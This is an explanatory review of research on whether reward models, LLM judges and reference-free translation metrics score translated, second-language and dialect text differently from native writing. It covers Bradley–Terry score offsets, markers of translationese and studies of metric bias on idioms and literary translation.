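# Do Reward Models Score Translated and Non-Native Text Differently?

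## What is being asked, and what would count as bias?

Reward models and LLM judges score the answers of language models. A reward model is trained on preference data, which records which of two answers people liked better, and it gives a numerical score to an answer to a prompt. An LLM judge is a language model that developers prompt or fine-tune to grade answers in words or numbers. Developers use both to train chatbots, filter data and rank systems on benchmarks. Some of the text these evaluators score comes from native speakers, some from translation systems, and some from people writing in a second language or in a dialect with little standing in schools and offices. The question is whether the origin of a text changes its score when the content stays the same.

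Suppose someone asks whether cooking oil has any nutritional value. A native English speaker writes, "Oil gives you energy and essential fatty acids, but don't eat too much of it." A translation system produces, "Oil supplies heat energy and necessary fatty acids, but the eating quantity should be limited." A learner writes, "Oil give energy and essential fatty acids, but you should not to eat too much." All three answers are factually correct and fifteen words long. What scores should a reward model give them?

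One natural answer is that the scores should be nearly equal. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) built that expectation into a benchmark for reward models. Its "Ties" subset consists of prompts with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if every right answer outscores every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong is larger than the spread among the right ones. By that standard, the scores for the three sentences about oil may differ a little, as long as a claim that oil contains no fat scores well below all of them. But "red" and "green" are equally good answers in every respect, and the three sentences may not be, because a native reader stumbles over "the eating quantity". The hard part of the problem is deciding whether a lower score for that sentence is an error or sound judgement, and it helps to know first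 where the scores come from.

### How a reward model gets its scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a procedure that many developers have since followed. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking was split into every possible pair of answers, giving 6 to 36 pairs, with the higher-ranked answer in each pair labeled chosen and the other rejected. The researchers then took a language model, removed the final layer that turns its internal state into word predictions, and trained it to output a single number for a prompt and answer together. There were about 40 contractors, and over 96 percent of the dataset was English.

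The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the pairs to the numbers. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers the chosen answer is then

P(chosen preferred) = σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as the chosen answer's score rises further above the rejected answer's. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss, −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)), over all pairs.

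Suppose the model gives the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the probability σ(1.5) is about 0.82 and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the difference would be −1.5, the probability 0.18 and the loss 1.70. The size of the weight update is proportional to one minus the probability, so the misordered pair changes the weights about four and a half times as much as the correctly ordered one.

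### What the training leaves open

Adding 4 to both scores leaves the difference at 1.5, so the loss doesn't change. As Nathan Lambert writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), "Only differences in scores matter". The constant can also vary from prompt to prompt, and a Ukrainian translation of an English prompt is a different prompt. A reward model could therefore score everything in one language 4 points higher and fit its training data exactly as well. The table shows this with invented scores and a filter that keeps any answer above 3.0.

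| | Chosen | Rejected | Difference | Loss | Answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answers in English | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.20 | neither |
| The same in another language | 6.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.20 | both |

The filter discards the good English answer and keeps the bad foreign one, although the model ranks both pairs correctly. Something similar happens with real models. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) describe a reward model scoring answers to a loaded question about free speech and hate speech. The model ranked the better answer first in both English and Ukrainian, but it scored the worse answer −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so a single cutoff removed the English version and kept the Ukrainian one.

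Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. They show that equivalent functions imply the same preferences and lead to the same best policy model when training maximises reward while holding the model close to its starting point. In that idealised setting a language-wide offset does no damage, because the policy model only chooses among answers to the same prompt. The offset does damage when someone compares scores across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, study this use, where a developer pools answers to many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring share. They note that shifting scores by prompt changes which answers are kept, even though the ranking of answers within each prompt stays the same.

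Developers have partial remedies. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes adding one constant so that the labellers' own demonstrations average zero, but this shifts scores in every language equally, so it cannot close a gap between languages. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) adds a penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls the pair's midpoint towards zero, and *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) uses the same penalty for a reward model that grades mathematical reasoning. The penalty applies only to prompts in the training set, so if nearly all of those are in English, it does not directly constrain the level of scores in Hindi. Training on absolute ratings instead of pairs does constrain the level, because the squared error grows as scores move away from the ratings, but only for the languages that people rated.

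The loss does not fix the level of a prompt's scores, but that level need not be random. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took six reward models and subtracted from each score the average score of reference answers to the same prompt, which removes the prompt's level but keeps the ranking of its answers. When they then selected the top 30 percent of answers by adjusted score, human ratings of the selected set fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The raw levels had carried information about which prompts had better answers. So a gap in average score between two languages is little evidence of bias if the answers differ in quality, and any test of bias has to match the content first.

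### Implied rewards and judges

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *M-REWARDBENCH*, a multilingual benchmark for evaluators, sort them into three types. Their "classifier" type is the reward model described above, with a single number as output. Their "implicit" type comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, which trains a policy model on preference pairs without building a separate reward model. The trained model still implies a reward:

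r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Here π is the probability of the answer under the trained model, π_ref is its probability under the model before preference training, and β is a constant that sets how far the two may diverge. Z(x) sums over every possible answer to the prompt, which takes too much computation to be practical. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, and people who use DPO models as evaluators leave it out. The remaining term measures how much preference training raised or lowered the probability of an answer. Clumsy wording is improbable under both models, and it lowers the reward only if preference training made it even less probable.

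LLM judges, the "generative" type, work from instructions. In a widely used template, reprinted in Lambert's textbook, the judge sees a question and two answers, then gives a short explanation followed by a verdict for one answer or a tie. In other templates, the judge sees a single answer and rates it, often from 1 to 5. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) writes the two modes as different functions. One takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which is a pointwise score. The other takes a prompt and two answers and returns a choice, which is a pairwise judgement. A scalar reward model can also supply a pairwise judgement, by comparing two pointwise scores.

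Benchmarks mostly report pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the evaluator ranks the chosen answer above the rejected one. An offset that raises both answers' scores equally does not change this figure. LLM judges can also have such offsets, even though they rate on a labelled scale, because a 4 for a Hindi answer may not represent the same quality as a 4 for an English one.

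### Three comparisons

Studies of text origin vary different things, and their results do not substitute for one another.

One way to test for bias is to keep the prompt fixed and compare translated and native answers in the same language. In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an LLM judge two versions of an answer, one written by a human and the other back-translated (translated into another language and back). In their "parallel setting", both versions are correct and mean the same thing, and their lengths differ by at most 5 percent. In one Chinese example, which answers the same question about oil, the human version uses the everyday words 是 ("is") and 但 ("but"), while the back-translated version uses the literary 乃 and 然. Bias can favour either kind of text, and here they look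 for a preference for the back-translated version. A weakness of the design is that the "human" side includes high-quality translations as well as original writing, so some pairs compare two translations.

One design compares scores for the same content in different languages, changing the language of the prompt and the answer together. Zhou and colleagues use it on parallel texts in 23 languages. A gap in scores may come entirely from the offset that Bradley–Terry training leaves free, so it may not appear in pairwise accuracy. Because the English texts are mostly originals and the others are translations of them, a difference between English and Hindi could also come from the language, the traces of translation, or both.

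One comparison is between native writing and non-native or dialect writing in the same language. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compares African American Language with White Mainstream English, the paper's term. Dialect speakers are native speakers, so this comparison doesn't test learner English, though both depart from the written standard. Mire and colleagues convert the prompt, the answers or both. Converting everything tests whether a reward model still picks the better answer in the dialect, while converting only one answer tests which variety gets the higher score.

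It matters whether the phrasing varies in the question or in the answer. If a learner's phrasing of a question lowers the score of an unchanged answer, or changes the ranking of two answers, the reward model works less well for that user. If the phrasing of the answer changes the score, the reward model favors one way of writing, and a policy model trained on it will learn to write that way. A per-prompt offset cannot explain this second effect, because both answers share the prompt. Bradley–Terry training constrains the resulting score gap only where the preference data contain pairs of answers that differ in this kind of phrasing. Without such pairs, the gap depends on how the network generalizes from other text.

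### When a score difference is a bias

Bias is a score difference that remains when two texts match in meaning, correctness and length. This is similar to the causal definition in *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), where the effect of an attribute on a reward model is the expected change in reward when only that attribute changes. Comparing average scores for two groups of texts does not measure this effect. For example, if the negative reviews in a dataset also contain more typos, a reward model that reacts only to typos will appear to react to negativity.

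Matched pairs are the obvious solution, but real ones are never perfect. When Reber and colleagues had a language model flip the sentiment of a text, it also corrected typos and altered the tone. They therefore have the model rewrite the text again, back to its original sentiment, and compare the two rewritten versions so that the side effects cancel. This method works poorly for translated text because the traces of rewriting are what researchers want to study, and putting them in both versions would cancel the effect along with the noise. Researchers have to check by other means that translation has not dropped a nuance, introduced an error or tidied up the original.

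A difference in scores can be deserved. Someone who asks a question in Chinese has to read the reply, and stilted phrasing makes it harder to read and sometimes harder to understand. A reward model that did not penalize such phrasing would train chatbots to write badly in Chinese. To distinguish deserved differences from bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues show the same pairs of answers to human readers. They call the rate at which an evaluator picks the altered answer its skew, and the rate at which it disagrees with the human majority its miscalibration. The two can differ widely. The models they tested preferred answers formatted as lists 89.5 percent of the time, yet the reward models among them disagreed with people on only about 15 percent of those pairs, because people liked the lists too. By this measure, a penalty for "the eating quantity" is legitimate to the extent that native readers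 would also impose it.

Human agreement is weaker support for a penalty when the text is in a dialect. "What my partner iPhone PIN?", one of the converted prompts in *Rejected Dialects*, follows the grammar of African American Language, so a reader who marks it down is penalising correct grammar. *Rejected Dialects* points out that people who do not speak the dialect often hear it as inferior or even offensive, and that the annotators behind preference data seldom represent the people who use the models. An evaluator that agreed perfectly with such annotators would reproduce their prejudice. A penalty for a correct dialect is much harder to defend than one for clumsy wording, although whether a chatbot should reply to speakers in their dialect remains an open question, and one for the speakers themselves. Learner English falls between the two. "Oil give energy" is an error by any standard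 of English, and it is fair to count it against an answer when the rubric covers language, but not when the rubric asks only whether the answer is right.

The fluency defence can excuse a lower score for awkward text, but not an evaluator that scores machine translation above an equally correct native sentence.

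## How do translated and second-language texts differ from native writing?

Most translated text sounds far less odd than "the eating quantity". A professional translation can be accurate, grammatical and pleasant to read, and still differ from native writing in how often it uses ordinary words. The linguist Martin Gellerstam described such differences in a 1986 study of Swedish novels translated from English, and named them translationese. Twitto, Ordan and Wintner (2015), in *SMT with Prediction of Translationese*, write that Gellerstam saw the differences as a statistical phenomenon, not a sign of poor work. Kunilovskaya (2026), in *Translationese as a Rational Response to Translation Task Difficulty*, adds that a text with no translationese may be closer to an adaptation, because its writer has cut or reshaped the message for new readers.

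### The proposed markers

Blum-Kulka and Levenston proposed in 1978 that translators simplify by using fewer different words and more common ones. For example, a translator may write "We must reduce the bureaucracy" where a native speaker says "We must cut the red tape". Simplification should lower a text's type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The cat saw the dog" has four different words out of five, so its ratio is 0.8. The ratio falls as a text gets longer, so only texts of equal length are comparable.

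Blum-Kulka described explicitation, translators' tendency to spell out what the original leaves to the reader. For example, a translator might turn "He missed the vote. His train was late" into "The minister missed the vote because his train was late." This replaces the pronoun with a noun and adds "because" to state a link that readers would have inferred.

In normalisation, a translation follows the usual patterns of the target language, sometimes to an exaggerated degree. For example, a speaker says "Growth, growth, growth. And then?" and the translator writes "Growth is important, but what should follow it?"

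Interference is the mark of the source language. Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, give a Chinese example, the sentence 胜利者被宣布出来, which renders "the winner was announced" almost word for word. It is grammatical, but Chinese uses the passive much less than English does, and here it sounds too formal. (No one translated this sentence. A language model wrote it in a school essay about a ping-pong contest.)

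Mona Baker argued in 1993 that some traces of translation are universal because they arise from the act of translating, whatever the languages. Gideon Toury emphasised interference from the source language, which differs from one language to the next. If the traces are universal, testing an evaluator on Chinese text back-translated through English gives some evidence about how it scores translations from Finnish. The test may give very little evidence if the traces come mostly from interference.

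### What classifiers can detect

In *Translationese and Its Dialects*, Koppel and Ordan (2011) tested both views on Europarl, a collection of speeches from the European Parliament with their translations. They combined original English speeches with English translations from Finnish, French, German, Italian and Spanish, then split the text into chunks of roughly 2,000 words. They described each chunk only by the frequencies of 300 function words, such as "the", "of" and "therefore", to prevent classification by topic. Their classifier distinguished translated chunks from original ones with 96.7 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Another classifier identified the source language of translated chunks with 92.7 percent accuracy, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

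Koppel and Ordan then trained classifiers on translations from one language and tested them on translations from another. Accuracy stayed at about 91 percent between French and Italian but fell to between 56 and 62 percent between Finnish and the three Romance languages. The word "me" helps to explain the drop. It appears 15 times per 10,000 words in original English, 3 times in translations from Finnish and 20 times in translations from German, so a classifier that learns from Finnish to treat "me" as a sign of original English will make errors on translations from German. But accuracy on the pairs with Finnish rose above 80 percent when Koppel and Ordan kept only the 20 words that best marked translated or original text across all five languages, so the results partly support both Baker and Toury.

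Some of the general differences fit explicitation. "He" and "she" were less than half as frequent in the translated speeches, while "therefore" was nearly twice as frequent and "moreover" more than four times as frequent. Not all of these differences appear in other kinds of writing. In newspaper articles translated from Greek, Hebrew and Korean, "moreover" was no more common than in original English. A classifier trained on the speeches was only 64.8 percent accurate on the newspaper articles.

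In *On the features of translationese*, Volansky, Ordan and Wintner (2015) compare the proposed markers by training classifiers on different sets of features. Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) list the accuracies below in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*.

| Feature | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Average sentence length | 65 |
| Average word length | 66 |
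| Type-token ratio | 72 |
| Pronouns | 77 |
| Punctuation | 81 |
| Function words | 96 |
| Sequences of three parts of speech | 98 |
| Triplets with at least two function words | 100 |

Measures of simplification (the lengths and the type-token ratio) are the worst at distinguishing translations from originals. Short grammatical sequences, which carry traces of the source language, are the best. Readers don't count such sequences, and Kunilovskaya notes that people, including translation experts, struggle to tell translations from originals. Because native readers barely notice these traces, it is harder to defend lower scores for good translations on grounds of fluency.

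The near-perfect figures also come from long texts. Earlier work that Kunilovskaya cites reached 80.0 percent for English and 88.8 percent for German on whole speeches of about 700 words. Single sentences are even harder to classify. Many chatbot answers are shorter than those speeches, so the origin of a single answer is much harder to identify than the table suggests.

### Fluent second-language speakers

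People who write in a second language also have two languages in mind. In *On the Similarities Between Native, Non-native and Translated Texts*, Rabinovich, Nisioi and colleagues (2016) asked whether non-native English resembles translated English. The texts again came from Europarl: 1.6 million words of English by native speakers from England, 0.8 million by members from countries other than the UK and Ireland, and 22.3 million translated into English by native speakers. The researchers shuffled the sentences within each variety, grouped them into chunks of about 2,000 words, and trained classifiers on 354 chunks of each variety.

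| Accuracy (%) | Native vs non-native | Native vs translated | Non-native vs translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesive markers ("because", "moreover") | 85.6 | 87.1 | 82.1 |
| Function words | 98.7 | 98.7 | 96.9 |
| Sequences of three parts of speech | 97.5 | 98.0 | 97.5 |
| Function words, sequences and sentence position combined | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 |

Native, non-native and translated English are easy to tell apart, though the last two are usually a little harder to separate from each other than from native English. Shuffling probably makes the task easier, because each chunk mixes many speakers and their individual habits average out.

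The resemblance shows more clearly when the computer gets no labels. Rabinovich and colleagues had an algorithm group the chunks by their function words alone. With three groups, it recovered the three varieties with more than 90 percent accuracy. With two, it put native English in one group and translated and second-language English together in the other.

They then compared the varieties on five measures, using 780,000 words of each. Compared with native texts, both non-native and translated texts had a lower type-token ratio, fewer rare words, idioms and personal pronouns, and more sentence transitions. "Red tape" and "figure out" appeared dozens of times in the native speeches and never in the others. "Moreover" was four times as frequent in the non-native and translated texts, and "to conclude" almost six times as frequent. On every measure except transitions, the translations fell between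 native and non-native English, which makes sense because the translators were writing in their mother tongue.

A speaker's first language leaves traces similar to those a source language leaves in translation. Rabinovich and colleagues trained one language model on English translated from Romance languages and another on English translated from Germanic languages, using only sequences of parts of speech. They then measured each model's perplexity on non-native speakers' English. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options at each step, so lower is better. For speakers of Romance languages, the Romance model scored 8.43 and the Germanic model 8.64. For speakers of Germanic languages, the gap was tiny, 8.77 against 8.79, and native German speakers went against the pattern.

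This probably does not extend very far to learners. Members of the European Parliament may speak any of the EU's 24 official languages, so those who choose English are confident in it, and they can make small corrections to the transcript. Even these fluent speakers differ from translators: they prefer "maybe" where translations have "perhaps", and their sentences average 26 words, compared with 30 in translations. Learners also make errors unrelated to translation, such as overextending rules ("he goed"), and research on second-language learning has found that Chinese and Spanish speakers pass through similar stages in mastering English negation and questions. Professionals translating into their first language do neither. An evaluator's treatment of translated text may therefore hint at how it treats a fluent second-language writer, but it is poor evidence of how it treats a learner who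 writes "Oil give energy".

### Machine translation narrows the vocabulary

Machine translation usually has a smaller vocabulary than human translation. *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation* (2025) compares human and machine translations of the same novels and counts the distinct lemmas (dictionary forms) from several lists of sentiment words. The human translators used more distinct lemmas from every list, while the machine repeated a smaller set more often. Differences in source content cannot explain the gap, since the originals were the same.

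*Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (Kunz, 2026) compared native English web text with web pages that the language model Gemma 3 had translated into English from 24 languages, using 100 megabytes of each. The type-token ratio was 4.8 percent for native English and between 2.0 percent (from Kinyarwanda) and 3.6 percent (from Javanese) for the translations. Some of the gap may come from differences in the pages' subject matter.

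Language models also tend to use a narrow vocabulary when they write without translating. The survey *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025) reports that all but two of the studies it covers found less lexical variety than in human writing. This complicates experiments on evaluators. When a language model back-translates a human answer, the result may carry traces of both translation and machine writing, and an evaluator that prefers it could be responding to either. Comparing it with a machine paraphrase in the same language would help to separate the two.

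### The English accent of language models

If the traces of translation also appear in text that a model writes directly in Chinese or German, the line between "translated" and "native" answers blurs further. Guo and colleagues collected 3,722 topics with Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese and French, and asked six models of 7 to 12 billion parameters to describe each topic in each language. They compared the models' vocabulary with that of the human articles using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

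JSD(P‖Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), with M = ½(P + Q).

P and Q are the word frequencies of the human and the model texts, M is their average, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The result is zero if each word is equally frequent in both texts. Two samples of human text also differ somewhat, and this difference serves as the baseline. On a percentage scale, the models scored between 23.3 and 30.4 for English, against a human baseline of 23.1, and between 33.3 and 41.0 for Chinese, against a baseline of 25.9.

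The grammar of Chinese text written by Meta's Llama 3.1 also showed English influence. Guo and colleagues counted part-of-speech patterns per 40,000 sequences. The pattern in "it was built", a pronoun followed by an auxiliary and a verb, occurred 175 times in native English, 10 times in native Chinese and 56 times in Llama's Chinese. Pairs of adjectives joined by "and" occurred 37, 4 and 22 times respectively. Annotators struggled to judge naturalness from single texts, because any one passive sentence looks fine and only the repetition is odd.

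Training can at least partly reduce a model's accent. Guo and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3.1 to prefer native Chinese answers over back-translated versions of them. The model's grammatical divergence from human text in question answering fell from 12.2 to 9.4.

Valentini and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3, both now old models, with classifiers trained only on human originals and human translations. The classifiers flagged 60.2 percent of Gemini's German passages as translated and 37.6 percent of Llama's. In Spanish the shares were 56.6 and 34.7 percent. A general machine style does not seem to explain this, because a stricter version of the test, using speeches by confirmed native speakers, found little or no translationese in the models' English. The shares were unexpectedly lower for Greek and Pashto, which have much less training text, perhaps because less of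 that text is translated from English. Valentini and colleagues leave open whether the models work internally in English or imitate the translations they were trained on.

In German, frequent use of *auch* ("also") was the strongest sign of original writing, while *äußerst* ("extremely") pointed to translation. The models mostly avoided *äußerst*, but their use of *auch* was closer to that of translations. Preference training may be responsible, if it removes odd words that people notice but doesn't correct word frequencies that they overlook. A native annotator flagged none of Gemini's German sentences, but this is weak support for this explanation because the annotator judged single sentences, the classifier was given passages of about 2,000 words, and the German sample had only 60 sentences, spread over several kinds of text.

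### Measuring translationese by degree

A verdict of "translated" or "original" gives no indication of how strong the traces are. Kunilovskaya uses a classifier's estimated probability that a passage is a translation as a graded score, and asks why some passages score higher than others. Her data come from a corpus of English and German parliamentary speeches with written translations and simultaneous interpretations, which Kunilovskaya and Pollkläsener (2026), in *EPIC-EuroParl-UdS*, describe. The hypothesis is that a translator under strain protects the content and lets naturalness slip. One measure of strain is the entropy of the translation choices,

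H(T|S) = −Σ P(t|S) log₂ P(t|S),

where P(t|S) is the share of cases in which translators render the source item S as t. Two equally common renderings give 1 bit, and eight give 3 bits. This entropy and the complexity of the source's syntax were the best predictors of the score, although difficulty explained only part of the variation. A test set of short, plain answers may then contain little translationese for an evaluator to react to.

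Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Translationese-index*, use a likelihood ratio instead. They had language models translate English passages into Chinese twice, once literally and once idiomatically, and fine-tuned two copies of a small model, one on each set. The index for a translation y of a source x is

T-index(y | x) = log P_literal(y | x) − log P_idiomatic(y | x).

If the copy trained on literal translations gives a log-probability of −40 and the other gives −46, the index is 6. Genre and author should affect both probabilities about equally, so subtraction removes most of their influence. When the copies were trained on passages from *Oliver Twist*, the index separated literal from idiomatic translations with 95.8 percent accuracy on held-out passages from the novel, and with at least 90 percent accuracy on other genres and on translations by another model. On machine translations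 produced without instructions to be literal, a version trained on more varied text correlated moderately (0.42) with human ratings of translationese, though people also disagreed with one another about these texts.

One of the baselines in this study was a Bradley–Terry reward model. When trained on the same *Oliver Twist* passages, it reached 94.7 percent accuracy on the novel but only about 87 percent on other genres, so what it learned was partly specific to the novel. When trained on the varied text, its correlation with human ratings was 0.41. A reward model can therefore learn to score translationese almost as well as a purpose-built measure, provided its preference pairs differ in translationese.

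### Two opposite predictions

These differences affect how predictable a text is to a language model. The surprisal of a word is −log₂ P(word | context), so a word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and a word with probability 1/64 has 6. Text with common words, stock connectives and few idioms should have low surprisal, while errors should raise it. For example, a model should assign "to" a low probability after "you should not", because a verb like "eat" normally follows.

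One proposed cause of score differences is that evaluators give higher scores to predictable text. If so, they should score smooth translations and fluent second-language writing above native writing. They should give lower scores to learner English that contains errors, clumsy literal translations like "the eating quantity", and any construction that is rare in the training data, including correct dialect grammar.

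Some evidence supports each half of this prediction. Liu and colleagues found that even the copy trained on idiomatic translations gave higher probability to the literal ones. But that model was given the English source, which makes a literal translation easier to predict, while a reward model is given only the prompt and the answer. Kunz tested small models on pairs of sentences that differ by one grammatical mistake. A model trained on a gigabyte of native English gave the correct sentence higher probability in 75 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance.

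Predictability also depends on the model's training. *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (2019) raises the possibility that high surprisal can reflect a model's failure to anticipate words that are in fact predictable. Kunz found that models trained on translated English were worse at predicting native web text than the model trained on native English. The best of them had a perplexity of 21.0, compared with 15.3 for the native-trained model. For many smaller languages, machine translation makes up a large share of the text on the web, and a model trained on that text may predict translations better than native writing.

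## What do reference-free translation metrics reward?

Researchers in machine translation have asked similar questions about their own evaluators. They have trained models to imitate human ratings and have run contests between these models since 2012, and they can often compare a literal and a natural version of the same sentence. Most of the relevant work concerns quality estimation, in which a model scores a translation using only the source text. These metrics resemble reward models because both take two pieces of text and return a number.

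### How a metric produces a score

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which "I don't speak Spanish!" receives a metric score of 25 out of 100 as a translation of "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian"). The paper describes a contest at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, whose human ratings are also used to train metrics.

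Annotators first mark the errors in a translation. Under the protocol WMT used for most languages in 2025, they then place the translation on a slider from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect"). Under a more detailed protocol, the errors determine the score. Each minor error subtracts about one point and each major error about five, so a translation with two minor errors and one major error scores −7.

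Developers then train a multilingual language model to read the source s and the translation t and output a score f(s, t) close to the human rating h, for example by minimising (f(s, t) − h)². The trained metric can score translations that nobody has rated. COMETKiwi, a widely used metric from 2022, has about 600 million parameters. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger one, built on Google's open language model Gemma 3 using WMT ratings from 2015 to 2023. MetricX metrics predict the amount of error, so lower scores are better.

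An LLM judge can do the same job without this training. Its prompt contains the source, the translation, and an instruction to score the translation from 0 to 100.

Older metrics need a reference, which is a human translation of the same source. BLEU, for example, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with the reference, so its score depends heavily on the reference. Lavie and colleagues found that BLEU's agreement with human raters was 0.15 lower, on a scale with a maximum of 1, for languages with poor references than for languages with good ones. Quality estimation avoids this problem because it needs no reference. It can therefore also be used outside tests, where there is nearly always no reference.

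### Literal translations of idioms

"That name doesn't ring a bell" can be translated into Spanish idiomatically, as "Ese nombre no me suena", or word for word, as "Ese nombre no toca una campana", which means that the name does not play a bell. In *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation*, Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026) collected 163 English sentences with both kinds of translation, spread over nine languages, and joined them into longer passages. They scored the passages with eleven metrics and ten LLM judges, then divided the average score of the literal translations by that of the idiomatic ones, inverting the ratio for MetricX. A ratio above 1 means that the literal translations scored better.

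| | Spanish | Greek | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi (2022) | 1.09 | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| MetricX-23 Large | 1.44 | 1.92 | 1.78 |
| MetricX-24 Large | 1.04 | 1.26 | 0.98 |
| MetricX-24 XXL | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 8B (LLM judge) | 0.91 | 2.30 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 4 31B (LLM judge) | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.28 |

Most of the 21 systems scored literal translations higher in at least some of the nine languages. Only Gemma 4 31B and the two larger versions of MetricX-24 scored idiomatic translations higher in all nine. Larger models do better, probably because an idiom's meaning can't be worked out from its parts and they can memorise more idioms. Training data also matter. MetricX-24 does much better than MetricX-23 at the same sizes. OLMo 3 32B, an LLM judge about as large as Gemma 4 31B but with far less multilingual training, scored literal translations higher in seven languages. Qwen3 8B was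 right in Spanish but badly wrong in Greek, the language with the least training text of the nine.

Marmonier and colleagues also mixed literal and idiomatic sentences within a passage. Gemma 4 31B ranked these mixtures almost perfectly in most languages, while MetricX-24 XXL often ranked the intermediate ones incorrectly.

However, a literally translated idiom is a mistranslation, so this test does not isolate style. A metric that scores the sentence about the bell higher has misjudged the meaning as well as the naturalness. Well-written translations show much subtler traces of translation, and the evidence on how metrics score them is weaker.

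Griebel and Underwood (2026), in *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, studied such prose in English translations of 106 novels. They replaced every word with its part of speech and trained a classifier to distinguish translated paragraphs from paragraphs of novels written in English, which it did with 76 percent accuracy. Translated paragraphs that more closely resembled original English tended to get lower COMETKiwi scores, but the correlation was only −0.08 after they controlled for length, so this resemblance accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in how paragraphs rank. The correlation was −0.08 for human translations, −0.05 for Google Translate, and +0.01 for TranslateGemma, a recent translation model.

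Even this weak correlation may not be a bias. A translator who recasts a sentence to sound natural may lose part of its meaning, and a metric that measures accuracy should then give a lower score. Liu and colleagues make a related point, that mild translationese can be acceptable when it keeps a translation accurate. The English novels in the comparison also date from 1800 to 1930, so the classifier may treat modern phrasing as a sign of translation. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes translation systems for 1,600 languages, manually compares metric scores with human judgements. It reports that the two agree in most cases, but that metrics tend to score literal translations too high.

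Other features have clearer effects. Griebel and Underwood found a correlation of −0.26 between a paragraph's length and its COMETKiwi score, about three times as strong as the one with fluency. Long paragraphs may be harder to translate, so *Penalizing Length* (2025) tests for length bias by comparing translations of different lengths that human raters consider equally good. *Watching the Watchers* (2024) compares translations that differ only in grammatical gender. Most metrics scored the feminine form lower, even when the context made clear that the person was a woman.

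### Machine translation against published human translation

If metrics reward closeness to the source, they should penalize professional literary translations most, because literary translators deliberately depart from the source. Early evidence came from metrics that use references. *Exploring Document-Level Literary Machine Translation with Parallel Paragraphs from World Literature* (2022) compared Google Translate with published human translations. BLEU and a similar metric, BLONDE, scored Google's version higher in over 60 percent of cases. BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings, scored the human version higher in 53.6 percent, barely better than chance.

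Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, repeated the comparison with much stronger machine translation and reference-free metrics. They took the openings of 15 recent novels in French, Polish and Japanese. Each had a published English translation, and a pipeline of AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 produced a second one. Fifteen avid readers compared the two versions in passages of about 300 words and chose the human translation in 522 of 772 comparisons (68 percent).

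| | Human translation | Machine translation | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi | 0.722 | 0.760 | higher |
| MetricX | 5.67 | 5.18 | lower |
| LiTransProQA (LLM judge) | 0.920 | 0.996 | higher |

All three metrics scored the machine translation better on average, and their scores correlated weakly or negatively with the readers' choices (between −0.07 and −0.32). Using only passages on which both readers agreed did not improve the correlations, because both usually chose the human version.

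The LiTransProQA result is the least informative, because the agents had checked their drafts with a modified version of the metric and revised passages that scored badly, which almost guaranteed a high score. This objection does not apply to COMETKiwi or MetricX. The MetricX result is more surprising, because the larger models of the same generation passed the test on idioms. Evidently, a metric can recognise idioms and still score machine translations above human translations that readers prefer.

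The readers, though, compared two English texts and chose the better prose, while the metrics also received the French, Polish or Japanese original and were trained to detect errors. A translator who drops a detail to keep a sentence moving may please the reader and still deserve a lower score for accuracy. Ferstler and colleagues did not ask bilingual experts to rate accuracy, so some of the gap between the metrics' scores and the readers' preferences may be justified.

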